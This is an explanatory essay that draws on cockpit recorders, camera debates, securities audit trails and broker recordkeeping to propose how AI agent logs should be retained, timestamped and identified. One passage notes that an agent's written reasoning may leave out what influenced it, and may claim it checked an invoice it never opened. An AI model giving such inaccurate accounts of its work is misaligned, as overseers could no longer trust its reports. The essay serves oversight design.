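The inequality suggests either reducing *d* by stopping the recorder sooner or increasing *W* by adding memory. US regulators tried the first approach for decades. In 1997 and again in 2003, the FAA issued guidance on preserving recordings, after the NTSB had asked it to make airlines add a step to their checklists. A 2006 FAA notice describes an incident at Heathrow in which a Boeing 777 was taxiing near a stationary Airbus A340. Somebody left the 777's 30-minute recorder running, and the airline's manuals had not properly explained which incidents required staff to save the recording.

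The latest attempt, the FAA's safety alert *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (July 2026), recommends that airlines' manuals tell staff to pull the CVR's circuit breaker after a reportable event. It suggests including the instruction in the manuals for maintenance and dispatch staff as well as pilots. Alaska Airlines had already made a similar change, which the NTSB thinks would probably have saved the recording from flight 1282 because the task would no longer have depended on the crew alone. The NTSB had asked the FAA to make such instructions compulsory, but the alert is voluntary.

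Instructions to preserve recordings can work only if someone realises that a reportable event has occurred. After a near miss at Austin in February 2023, both aircraft kept operating and lost their recordings. More memory helps even when nobody becomes aware of the event for several hours.

A February 2026 FAA rule raises the minimum recording time from two hours to 25 for new aircraft that must carry a CVR. European and international standards have required 25 hours since 2021 on new aircraft over 27,000 kg, so the equipment already existed. Congress had set the compliance dates for airliners in a 2024 law, and the FAA added dates for other aircraft. The table is based on the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice to operators. "Airliners" means aircraft that US airlines operate, plus other aircraft with at least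 30 seats that were designed for airlines.

| Aircraft | When they need a 25-hour CVR |
|---|---|
| New airliners | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

Makers of business aircraft objected that their customers mostly fly short trips and do not need 25 hours of recording. The FAA replied that incidents had occurred on the first leg of a journey and gone unreported until the aircraft had flown several more. The FAA was right, because the recording has to be kept until the incident is reported, however short the flight was. Pilots' unions objected on privacy grounds.

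For a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and some cost almost the same. The FAA estimates a total cost of $69.7 million over 20 years, using the highest price and discounting future costs at 7% a year.

Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs more, because the operator has to buy a new unit. The FAA assumed a price of $25,000 and a fleet of 23,273 aircraft, which comes to about $582 million before installation. The NTSB estimated that about 13,500 aircraft needed a new recorder, and L3Harris, a recorder maker, estimated 8,243. At the FAA's price, recorders for those fleets would cost about $338 million and $206 million. The NTSB pointed out that airlines could swap the recorders during routine maintenance.

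The FAA left retrofitting out of its rule because it wanted to study the costs further and because Congress had already ordered airlines to retrofit by 2030, while stating that the law should not widen or delay the FAA's rule. That deadline applies to existing airliners without further FAA action, but older business jets outside the law can keep their two-hour recorders. The NTSB notes that an aircraft can stay in service for more than 40 years.

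Even with a 25-hour limit, an airliner with its power on for 15 hours a day would start to overwrite the recording of an incident less than two days later. The crew or the airline still has to stop the recorder before then, but they have at least a day to do it instead of two hours.

### Recorders that stop too soon

A recorder can also stop too early if it loses power before the accident is over. Jeju Air flight 2216 crashed at Muan in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both of its recorders had stopped about four minutes before impact, much as Swissair 111's had. When an engine separated from an American Airlines DC-10 at Chicago in 1979, the CVR lost power and missed the last 31 seconds of the flight.

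The remedy is backup power, which investigators requested after the Swissair crash. The FAA says the latest recorders have a built-in battery that lets them record to the end of the flight if the aircraft's electrical system fails. In a car, capacitors power the recorder just long enough to copy the data.

Software has an equivalent weakness. Programs often collect log entries in temporary memory and write them to disk in batches because this is faster. If the machine fails, it loses the latest entries, which are the ones most likely to explain the failure. To prevent this, an agent's software can save a description of each action to disk before carrying it out, then add the result afterwards. This slows the agent slightly, but an action with no recorded result shows up as unfinished, whereas with batches it might not appear in the log at all.

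### Choosing a window for an agent log

A CVR records sound at a steady rate, so two hours of memory always holds two hours. An agent log records events, so a fixed-size buffer covers less time when agents are busier. A loop buffer that holds two hours of events from one agent would hold only 7,200 ÷ 1,000 = 7.2 seconds if 1,000 equally active agents shared it. An agent stuck repeating a failed tool call would shorten that time further and could overwrite the entries that show how it got stuck. Separate buffers would stop agents from overwriting one another's records, but a stuck agent could still overwrite its own.

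An operator who keeps only a short record of each action may not need to overwrite anything for a long time. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added about 512 bytes per event. If 1,000 agents each performed one action every second, records of that size would take up about 44 gigabytes a day, or 16 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. The web pages, documents and screenshots that the agents read would take up far more space and may contain customers' private data, so there are good reasons to delete them sooner.

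The Alaska Airlines aircraft carried both kinds of record. Its quick access recorder held detailed data, but only for the last nine flights. The two computers that controlled cabin pressure stored little more than fault messages, but these went back to the aircraft's delivery. They showed that a warning light had come on during four flights between 10 November and 4 January. The detailed data covered only the last two of those flights. The faults turned out to be unrelated to the door plug, but investigators could establish that the warnings had a common pattern because the fault messages covered all four flights.

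An operator could save space by keeping the full log only after a trigger, such as a tool error, an action blocked by a safety check, a human override or spending above a limit. Software can detect these easily, as a car can detect a sudden change in speed, but many of an agent's mistakes will not set off any of them. Suppose an agent relies on an outdated email and pays an invoice into a supplier's old bank account. Every tool call succeeds and the amount is normal. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days unless a trigger occurs, and the supplier complains after 45 days, the record of the email and the agent's reasoning will be gone. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 had this structure, with retention for 30 days by default and up to two years after a detected violation. Such a policy works better for misuse that a monitor can recognise than for ordinary errors.

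An operator should therefore record continuously and use triggers only to choose which records to keep longer. To set the default retention window, it could measure how long past mistakes took to be discovered, much as NHTSA measured how long drivers' actions took. If 90% of the mistakes were found within four months, the window should be at least four months plus the length of the longest task. Even that would probably be too short, because the measurement leaves out mistakes that nobody has found.

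## Choosing how closely to record the operator: the dispute over cockpit cameras

Recording for longer doesn't help if the recorder never captures what investigators need. Flight data can show that a switch moved, and the voice recorder may have captured the pilots' reactions, but often neither shows who moved it. A cockpit image recorder, a crash-protected camera system that films the instruments, controls or crew, could show this. Accident investigators have asked for these recorders for more than 25 years. Some helicopters now carry them, but no major aviation authority requires them in airliners.

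### What the investigators could not see

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (April 2000) asked the FAA to require image recorders in commercial aircraft that already had to carry a flight data recorder (FDR) and a cockpit voice recorder (CVR). It cited five investigations, the earliest of which concerned a 1989 incident involving USAir flight 105 at Kansas City. Pilots were starting to make selections on electronic displays, and the NTSB noted that neither recorder would register some of these selections.

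Two of the other cases were fires, on ValuJet flight 592 in 1996 and Swissair flight 111 in 1998. Investigators did not know how much smoke the pilots had faced, whether they had noticed early signs of fire, or whether their procedures had cleared any of the smoke. In the Swissair case, investigators also did not know which instruments still worked near the end of the flight, or whether the smoke had overcome the crew.

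SilkAir flight 185 crashed in Indonesia in December 1997, killing 104 people. Both recorders had stopped before the Boeing 737 began its rapid descent, the CVR about six minutes before the FDR. Investigators found no fault that would explain this, so someone in the cockpit may have pulled the circuit breakers. A camera could have lost power the same way, so the NTSB wanted image recorders to have ten minutes of independent power and the breakers for all recorders to be out of the crew's reach during flight. Crews had kept access to the breakers so that they could keep a recording from being overwritten after an incident, particularly when CVRs held only 30 minutes. The NTSB cited the planned move to two-hour CVRs as a reason to end that access, but two-hour recordings later proved too short in many cases.

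EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in October 1999 with 217 people aboard. Its FDR, which sampled more than 150 parameters, recorded the autopilot disconnecting at about 33,000 feet. Eight seconds later, the elevators, which pitch the aircraft up or down, moved sharply nose-down. In the last 15 seconds, the captain's elevator pointed nose-up and the first officer's nose-down, and the engine levers moved to cut-off. The NTSB had no direct evidence of who had done these things.

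The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that in 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs, and that Egypt's aviation authority rejected this finding, partly because the two agencies disagreed about what he meant by a religious phrase he kept repeating. A camera would probably have settled who moved the controls, but it could not have shown what he intended.

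### Reading instruments from pictures

The FAA tested cockpit cameras in mid-2005 with the NTSB and two equipment makers. According to Rosenkrans (2007), they fitted several imaging systems to a simulator and a King Air, a small turboprop aeroplane, and flew the aeroplane in varied conditions. They wanted to know whether altitude, airspeed and other values read from the images would match those recorded by the FDR.

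The NTSB derived more than 50 parameters equivalent to FDR data, according to a 2010 FAA letter that Canada's accident investigators summarise in their file on one of their own recommendations, TSB (2003). The FAA added that the trial had revealed several weaknesses that would need fixing before any mandate, but the summary does not list them. New airliners already have to record more parameters than the NTSB derived, so the result is more useful for aircraft that have no FDR.

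### The British simulator study

*The Effectiveness of Image Recorder Systems in Accident Investigations* (2006), a UK Civil Aviation Authority study known as CAP 762, examined whether pictures would help explain an accident. The authority fitted a Boeing 737 simulator with a voice recorder and five cameras. Four filmed the instruments and controls from behind and above the pilots. The fifth filmed the whole cockpit, and investigators were to use its pictures only as a last resort.

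One captain and two first officers from the British pilots' union flew four scenarios that accident investigators and other captains from the union had written to overload the crew. In one, a tyre burst and the aircraft lost all hydraulic pressure. In another, an engine failed, the first officer's displays went blank and smoke entered the cockpit.

The CAA gave the sound and flight data to a German investigator and the pictures to a French one. Neither knew the scenarios. Each wrote a report, then received the other's material and wrote a second report.

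The pictures did add information. They could show a pilot trying and failing to do something, such as deploy the thrust reversers. An FDR would show only that the reversers had not deployed, so investigators might blame the pilots for not trying. The pictures also showed the first officer's displays going blank. An FDR can store a reading that never appeared on the pilot's screen, and without a picture, investigators might think the pilot ignored it.

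But what the investigators noticed depended on what they already knew. The French investigator saw the pilots put on oxygen masks but did not report smoke. The German investigator had already heard the crew say there was smoke, and when he received the pictures he saw it coming from an air outlet. When the whole project team examined the pictures, they could not be sure whether they showed smoke or a change in the light.

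Something similar seems to have happened with the sound. The German investigator's first report did not mention the blank displays, and the CAA concluded that the crew had never discussed them. But the French investigator, who had already seen the screens go dark, wrote in his second report that the first officer said he had lost his screen. Both investigators seem to have found what they expected from the earlier evidence.

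Working from pictures alone, the French investigator also wrongly suggested that birds might have hit an engine, but dropped the idea after receiving the sound and data. Neither investigator identified the burst tyre or commented on the crew's excessive workload, which supporters of cameras had expected pictures to reveal.

The CAA called the results "mixed". It warned that pictures are so compelling that people may not realise they have misread them, and recommended that only specially trained people interpret them, always alongside other evidence. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch blamed the mistakes on the use of one-person teams, because in a real investigation several people would check each finding against wreckage and witnesses. This is a fair defence, but it means the study cannot show how often a full team would be misled. The CAA withdrew the study in November 2026 without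 publishing a reason.

### The pilots' case and the investigators' reply

Pilots object that a camera is more intrusive than a microphone and may make them fly worse. The CAA reviewed psychological research and agreed, concluding that people perform complex tasks less well when watched and mind having their faces recorded more than their voices. They can get used to a camera, but an emergency may make them aware of it again.

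The CAA did not measure any of this on its own pilots. One of its two main sources was a 1965 article by the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who argued that an audience improves performance on well-practised tasks and impairs it on unfamiliar ones. If he was right, a camera may do little harm on a routine flight but could impair the crew's performance in an emergency they have never practised.

Camera placement can reduce the intrusion. The NTSB said in 2000 that cameras need not point at the pilots' faces, and the CAA recommended considering a ban on cameras that did. In the CAA's trials, forward-facing cameras could reveal an intruder, a fight or two people swapping seats without showing the head and shoulders of a pilot who was sitting normally. A pilot who collapsed backwards was harder to detect, because investigators would have to infer the collapse from several minutes without hand movements.

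Better placement does not stop a recording from leaking. At an NTSB hearing in 2004, the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest US pilots' union, cited the cockpit sound recording from a 1995 American Airlines crash in Colombia. NBC broadcast it in 2000, although US law already kept broadcasters from obtaining such recordings from US accidents. The union also complained that prosecutors and employers could use recordings against pilots. It called the benefits of video "vastly overrated" and wanted better flight data instead.

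Investigators reply that cameras would help them reach findings faster and with more certainty, and that the law already forbids disclosing the recordings. The TSB calls image recording "a reliable and objective means" of finding out what happened, which would leave investigators more time to work out why. It adds that Canadian law and the international rules on accident investigation now protect images as well as sound. These protections depend on each country's willingness to enforce them. The British study also gives some reason to doubt that image recording is objective.

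The best evidence for the investigators' position comes from a helicopter accident. For decades, nobody could establish why some Robinson helicopters broke up in flight, and people disagreed over whether to blame the pilots or the design. The Air Current reports that in June 2025, Australian investigators used cockpit video and flight data to explain how the pilot and the design had both contributed to the break-up of a Robinson R66 in turbulence. Robinson is revising its guidance to pilots as a result.

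That same month, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed at Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. The preliminary report says that the engines' fuel switches moved to cut-off just after take-off. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. Video of the switches would probably have shown which pilot was right.

The investigators have weakened their own case by asking for more than accident evidence. The NTSB's *Install Crash-Resistant Recorders and Establish Flight Data Monitoring Programs*, updated in 2022, argues that recorders would also prevent crashes "by allowing crew actions to be evaluated regularly". It is mainly about charter and sightseeing operators, but airline pilots fear this use because a camera installed to explain accidents could then be used to supervise them.

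For about 15 years, the FAA told the NTSB that it had found no compelling evidence for requiring cameras, without mentioning the unions' concerns. In 2020 it began to cite privacy and security. Congress came close to acting in June 2023, when a House bill included a requirement for 25 hours of cockpit video in airliners, but the requirement was gone from the next version a month later.

### One committee, two answers

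The FAA also asked an advisory committee, whose members included aircraft operators, manufacturers and unions, for recommendations. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025) opposes image recorders in airliners but recommends requiring them in commercial helicopters.

The committee accepted that images from an airliner's cockpit could help investigators, but it opposed requiring them because of leaks and because airliners fly to countries where prosecutors might use the video against the crew. It also worried about cost. An airliner might need five or six cameras with crash protection and their own power supply, and no manufacturer was yet making a recorder certified to the relevant FAA standard.

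The committee added that video needs much more memory than sound, especially if it has to cover 25 hours. This is a weak objection. A European specification from 2003 asks for four pictures a second of the whole cockpit for the last 30 minutes, and one a second for the 90 minutes before that. Rosenkrans puts this at 12,600 pictures, or about three gigabytes per camera. At the same rates, 25 hours would require

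4 × 1,800 + 1 × 88,200 = 95,400 pictures,

or about 23 gigabytes. Six cameras would fill less than 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary phone can hold. Crash-protected memory costs more, but certification, wiring and maintenance are likely to cost more still.

The committee preferred to record what appears on the pilots' screens, which switches they use, and more flight data, rather than use cameras. It pointed out that a camera may show a pilot's foot on a moving rudder pedal, but not whether the foot is pushing the pedal or following it. A sensor that measures force on the pedal could distinguish the two.

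For helicopters on charter and other on-demand flights, the committee wanted both image and sound recorders. It would accept cheap equipment, even consumer cameras with ordinary memory cards, because investigators had recovered data from about 85% of devices that did not meet the crash-survival standard for light recorders. For helicopters with fewer than ten seats, two pictures a second would be enough.

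The main reason for the difference is that airliners already have two good recorders, while many helicopters have none. In an aircraft without recorders, a camera may provide the only record of an accident, but in an airliner it adds to what investigators already have. The committee's opposition to a blanket rule requiring helicopters with both an FDR and a CVR to add a crash-protected camera supports this explanation. It suggested requirements that varied with the aircraft's size and use.

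Privacy explains the difference less well, because helicopter pilots have as much privacy to lose. The committee's helicopter recommendations even describe the camera as a deterrent to rule-breaking and a tool for evaluating pilots' performance. The Air Current notes that many pilots of small aircraft have no union, so manufacturers have faced little resistance to installing cameras. The committee did not give this as a reason, but its recommendations would have pilots with less bargaining power filmed more closely and for more purposes.

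Britain had already made a similar distinction. After a police helicopter crashed in 2013, the CAA introduced image recorders for police and rescue helicopters from December 2016.

In March 2026, Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) stopped pressing for cockpit cameras in airliners. It had recommended them in 2003, after investigating the Swissair crash. Transport Canada, the regulator, first promised to require them, then said it would wait for an international rule, and in 2013 said it would send no more updates. The TSB repeatedly rated this response "Unsatisfactory". When it closed the file, it raised the rating to "Satisfactory in Part", although no country had passed the rule it wanted.

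The TSB's reasons were that technical standards now existed, further progress was unlikely, and other recordings kept the remaining risk low. It closed the file because regulators could not agree, but it still believes that cameras would substantially improve investigations.

### What to record around an agent

The designer of an agent log can record the agent's acts, its stated reasoning, or the people who instruct it. A record of acts (tool calls and their results) is similar to FDR data. The stated reasoning is more like cockpit sound. The British study found that experienced crews often act together without speaking, and a model's stated reasoning can also leave out what actually influenced it.

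Written reasoning can also mislead the way pictures do, because a fluent explanation is easy to believe. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it checked an invoice, a reader may not notice that the agent never made a tool call to open it. As a precaution based on the study, one investigator could start with the tool calls and another with the reasoning, and they could compare their accounts before either reads the rest.

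Recording the people who instruct the agent is the option most like a camera on the crew. The log needs their instructions and approvals, because these are inputs to the agent. But some employers may also want to film the person at the keyboard, or record their other windows and deleted drafts. This would expose employees to the risks that pilots fear, and would rarely help explain what the agent did.

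The committee's alternative for airliners is a better model. The log should keep an exact copy of what the agent showed the person, along with their answer and the time. Suppose an agent asks a clerk to approve a payment, and the window shows the supplier's name but not the bank account number. If the account number is wrong and the log records only the approval, the clerk will seem to have missed the error. A copy of the window would show that the number was never on the screen.

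Some agents work by clicking through ordinary programs that keep no useful record of their own. Screenshots may be the only evidence of what such an agent did, which leaves the investigator in the same position as one investigating a helicopter that had no FDR. The operator should keep the screenshots, but run the agent in a separate account so that the screenshots do not also capture an employee's private messages.

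## Identifying which algorithm acted, and in what order: securities trading

Running an agent in its own account separates its actions from an employee's, but doesn't show which version of the agent acted, or whether it acted before or after some other program. Securities regulators have faced the same problem since most trading became electronic. EU law requires each firm to label its trading algorithms. The United States built a single, very large database of orders, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now wants to take over and make cheaper.

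### The life of one order

Suppose a pension fund pays an investment firm to manage its money. One of the firm's programs decides to buy 10,000 shares in a company. A second program splits the purchase into small orders and chooses an exchange for each. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard under the EU's MiFID II directive on securities markets, calls the first program an investment decision algorithm and the second an order execution algorithm.

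The exchange that receives one of these orders has to keep a record of it under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017). These are the main identifiers in the record:

| What the exchange records | Identifier | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that submitted the order | Legal entity identifier, a 20-character company code | An outside issuer |
| The firm's client | The same kind of code, or a national identifier for a person | An outside issuer, or usually the person's country |
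| The algorithm that made the investment decision | A code of up to 50 characters | The investment firm |
| The algorithm that executed the order | A code of up to 50 characters | The investment firm |
| The order | A code unique to that order book, security and day | The exchange |
| Each event in the order's life | A sequence number | The exchange |

If a person made the decision or executed the order, that person's national identifier goes in place of the algorithm's code. The two fields separate the choice of shares from the way the firm bought them. If the price jumped because the firm sent too many orders at once, an investigator would start with the execution algorithm. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder for AI agents similarly stores both the action the model proposed and the command that ran.

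The exchange then records the date and time of every change, cancellation, rejection and execution. A list of completed trades would be much shorter, but it would miss some kinds of manipulation. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of demand. An agent log needs to include unsuccessful actions for the same reason. If an agent tries to delete five files and a permission check blocks four of the attempts, a log of successful actions will show only a single unremarkable deletion.

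Exchanges can store all this however they like, but must convert it to a standard format when a regulator asks for it. They also record each order's type twice, once using the exchange's own categories and once using two categories that all exchanges share. Adding a few shared categories to Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for robots would make different manufacturers' logs easier to compare, while letting manufacturers keep their own decision codes.

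The exchange's record has gaps. It covers only the submitting firm's immediate client, not that client's own clients. If the firm combines several clients' orders, the client field contains only a flag meaning "aggregated". If the pension fund had used its own program to choose the shares, the field for the investment decision would be blank, because the submitting firm had not made that decision. The record would identify the fund but not its program.

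The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which covers firms' reports to regulators on completed transactions, addresses part of this problem. An investment firm that passes an order to a second firm can leave the reporting to the second firm only if it also passes on certain details, including the code of the person or algorithm that made the investment decision at the first firm. Otherwise the first firm has to report the transaction itself.

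### Deciding when an algorithm is a new one

Firms create the codes that identify their own algorithms, but Article 8 of the regulation on transaction reports requires each code to be "unique for each set of code or trading strategy". The FCA, the British financial regulator, reproduces the article in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*.

Identifying an algorithm by its set of code or trading strategy is hard because either can change without the other. When a programmer fixes a bug, the code changes but the strategy stays the same. When a manager changes a setting so that the program buys rising shares instead of falling ones, the strategy changes but the code might not. If a firm issued a new identifier for every small edit, it would be hard to follow one program's trading over several months. If it never issued a new one, an investigator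 could not tell from the order records which version had been running.

The European Commission wants the codes because people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse". A court cannot fine a program, but the code lets a regulator pick out all the orders that came from one program and ask the firm who wrote it, who approved it and who was running it that day.

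When several people and algorithms contribute to one trade, the firm has to name the one that was "primarily responsible", using criteria it set beforehand. Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder for the firm to choose a convenient program to blame after a scandal. But the report names only one contributor, so the regulator would have to ask the firm about the others. An agent log has room to list every model that contributed to an action, including those to which the agent delegated part of the work.

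### Reconstructing a crash across many markets

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the crash prompted the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US database of orders.

Before the CAT, US regulators had plenty of records, but they were spread across many systems, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Since the late 1980s, brokers had answered requests about completed trades through a system called electronic blue sheets, which did not cover cancelled orders. Shares and options had separate audit trails, and individual exchanges kept their own. To follow trading across all of them, staff had to translate the records into one format and match them on shared fields, but some records had no suitable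 field in common. The SEC describes the process as cumbersome, slow and prone to error.

In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to build a single audit trail. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported that the system was complete in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

The CAT solves the matching problem by linking each report to the next. Suppose a broker receives an order and sends it to a second broker, who sends it to an exchange. All three report what they did and attach identifiers to the order. The central database uses the identifiers to join the reports into a chain, then gives the chain a single number. A regulator can use that number to follow the order from the first broker to its execution or cancellation.

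The chain also helps to establish the sequence of events. The exchange cannot have received the order before the second broker sent it, even if the exchange's timestamp is earlier. Similarly, if an agent attached an identifier to every request it sent to another system, and both sides logged the identifier, an investigator could match the two logs without relying on their clocks.

### Clock errors

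Links cannot show the order of events in separate chains. If one trader cancelled an order at about the time another made a purchase on a different exchange, only the timestamps can show which came first.

Events on a single exchange are easier to put in order. Under the EU rules, the exchange timestamps almost all of them with the clock of its matching engine, the system that pairs buyers with sellers. It also numbers them in sequence, so two events with the same timestamp still have a definite order. Ordering events across exchanges or firms depends on how closely their clocks agree.

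If the rules allow clock A to be wrong by up to *a* and clock B by up to *b*, in either direction, the difference between their timestamps can be wrong by up to *a* + *b*. An investigator can be sure which event came first only if the timestamps differ by more than that.

In November 2026, the SEC proposed limiting the error of most clocks used in trading to 50 milliseconds, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two compliant clocks could therefore disagree by 100 milliseconds, which is enough to put events in the wrong order. Suppose firm A stamps a cancellation at 10:00:00.000 and firm B stamps a purchase at 10:00:00.080. If A's clock is 50 milliseconds slow and B's is 50 milliseconds fast, the cancellation happened at 10:00:00.050 and the purchase at 10:00:00.030, so the purchase came first despite its later timestamp.

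The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. Spread evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour session, that would be about 2.6 million events every 100 milliseconds. Most would concern different securities, so their order would rarely matter, but an investigator looking at a sudden crash in one share might care about thousands of them.

Tighter limits on clock error reduce the problem but don't remove it. Two clocks that are each accurate to 100 microseconds can still disagree by 200. Adding decimal places to the timestamp doesn't help. The EU's format has room for millionths of a second, but the last digits mean little if the clock is off by a thousandth. The SEC's proposal would allow an error of a whole second for clocks that firms use only for manual orders and reports on how they allocated shares among clients, so two such clocks could disagree by two seconds.

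The proposal would also require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and to keep the results for at least three years. This would be worth copying for agents, because an investigator who knows that a clock was 30 milliseconds slow that morning can correct for it. If the log contains only timestamps, the investigator has to assume the largest error the rules allow.

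### The cost of collecting everything

The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016, the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025. Building it had cost $518 million by the end of 2022, almost eight times the original estimate, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*.

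Much of the overrun came from the volume of data. The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day, less than a tenth of the 2024 figure. The plan's estimates implied a running cost of about $3.80 per million records. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million, so each record seems to have cost less than planned. The planners wrongly assumed that volumes would stay near the level they knew.

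Options were a large part of the growth. Trading firms' computers constantly update their quotes, the prices at which they offer to buy or sell, and the median number of US options quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the exchanges proposed to save money by leaving out the quotes of options market makers, the firms that continually offer to both buy and sell. After this and other attempts to cut costs, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million. A central database of agents' actions is likely to grow similarly, because agents can check a web page or retry a failed call thousands of times a day at almost no cost.

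Privacy was the other main objection. The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the database. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). SEC commissioner Hester Peirce objected to the surveillance itself as well as the risk of theft, defending people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing" (FindKnowDo, *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*).

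The SEC relaxed its requirements for personal data in stages. In 2020, it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025, it extended the exemption to the names, addresses and years of birth of Americans. In January 2026, it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the personal data they already held.

Each customer still has a code in the CAT, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers without knowing who it is. To learn the name, they have to ask a broker. This is a good compromise, because finding suspicious patterns mostly doesn't require names. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after a leak of case files at the SEC, the American Securities Association argued that personal data remained a risk and called for the removal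 of "retail investor identifiers". The SEC had already removed names from the CAT by then, so the association presumably meant the codes.

In 2023, the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass all of their CAT costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the model as arbitrary but left the CAT itself in place. In March 2026, the SEC approved a two-year replacement. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the CAT fee for each trade. The same two challengers are also challenging that order in court.

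On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data, but directly to the SEC or a body it chose. Randall reports that the plan is meant to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. Nasdaq, Citadel and the main brokers' association all support having Congress fund the CAT. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so for now the exchanges and FINRA remain in charge.

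Better Markets has urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT any further, and the SEC says the CAT is still the only source of order data across all markets. But regulators can make records comparable without collecting them all centrally. Under EU rules, each exchange keeps its own order data and must use a prescribed format when regulators request it. This would be a cheaper way to start logging AI agents. Its weakness is that the regulator has to know whom to ask, and after an event like the flash crash it might have to ask hundreds of firms.

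### Giving an AI agent an identity

A trading algorithm can change in its code or its strategy. An AI agent has more parts that can change separately, including the model, the standing instructions and the tools. If a company's invoice agent went through four versions of the model, ten of the instructions and five sets of tools in a year, there would be 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 possible combinations. If they all shared one identifier, an investigator could not tell which change had started a run of wrong payments, but giving each its own identifier might keep a supervisor from noticing that the same agent had been making similar mistakes all year.

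The log should therefore contain two codes. The first would identify the agent that does a particular job for a particular operator. It would stay the same through updates, but the operator would have to issue a new one if it moved the agent to a different job, such as from paying invoices to screening job applicants. The second would be a hash of the agent's exact configuration. Software can calculate the hash automatically, so nobody has to judge whether an edit is important enough to require a new code.

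A hash shows that something changed but not what, so the operator also has to keep the old instructions and tool descriptions. The model is harder to identify because many operators use one that runs on another company's computers, and they can record only the version name that the company gives them. If the company changes the model without changing the name, the hash will stay the same. Sokolov's security chips are meant to detect a similar substitution by the operator.

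The operator is the obvious choice to issue both codes because it knows when it has changed the agent. Its codes would only have to be unique among its own agents if each log also included an identifier for the operator from an outside issuer, as EU order records do for firms. But an operator that issues its own codes can also give an agent a new code after the old one has become associated with accidents.

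An outside issuer could prevent this by issuing a second name for the same job only if it is linked to the first. The SEC already issues numbers to large traders, such as those that trade at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day. Each trader must give its number to every broker it uses, so the SEC can gather its trades from all of them. A similar register would make sense for business agents that make many payments or act on many other companies' systems. It would be a bad idea for personal agents, because using the same number everywhere would make their owners easy to track.

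## Storing records beyond the firm's control: broker-dealer rules

An identifier helps an investigator only if nobody has altered the record that contains it, and the firm that keeps the record may have the strongest motive to alter it. Dishonest brokers have changed or destroyed order tickets to conceal fraud, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Fines Firms for WORM Problems*. The SEC therefore regulates how broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, store their records, and it requires a named person or company to promise regulators access to them. However, its largest recordkeeping penalties have been for messages that never entered the firms' record storage.

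### What firms must keep, and for how long

The SEC adopted two recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers in 1940. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a broker-dealer must create. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep those records and others that arise in the ordinary course of business, such as emails. There were 3,298 registered broker-dealers in August 2025, according to the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025). The table gives the main retention periods from the current text of Rule 17a-4, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

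| Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily lists of purchases and sales, the firm's ledgers, customers' account ledgers | Six years |
| Order memoranda, business communications, bank statements, written agreements | Three years |
| The terms on which a customer opened an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance and supervision manuals, with every revision | Three years after the firm stops using the manual |
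| Articles of incorporation, minute books | The life of the firm and any successor |

The firm must keep each record in the first two rows "in an easily accessible place" for the first two years. The SEC says it needs the longer periods because regulators have limited budgets and examine each firm only periodically. The same applies to agent logs. If an auditor visits every two years and the operator deletes logs after one, half of the agent's activity will be missing from the logs the auditor sees.

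The retention period for manuals is a good model for an agent's standing instructions because it begins when the firm stops using the manual. If an operator wrote an instruction in 2024 and its agents followed it until 2028, a three-year period that began in 2024 would let the operator delete the instruction in 2027, while the agents were still following it.

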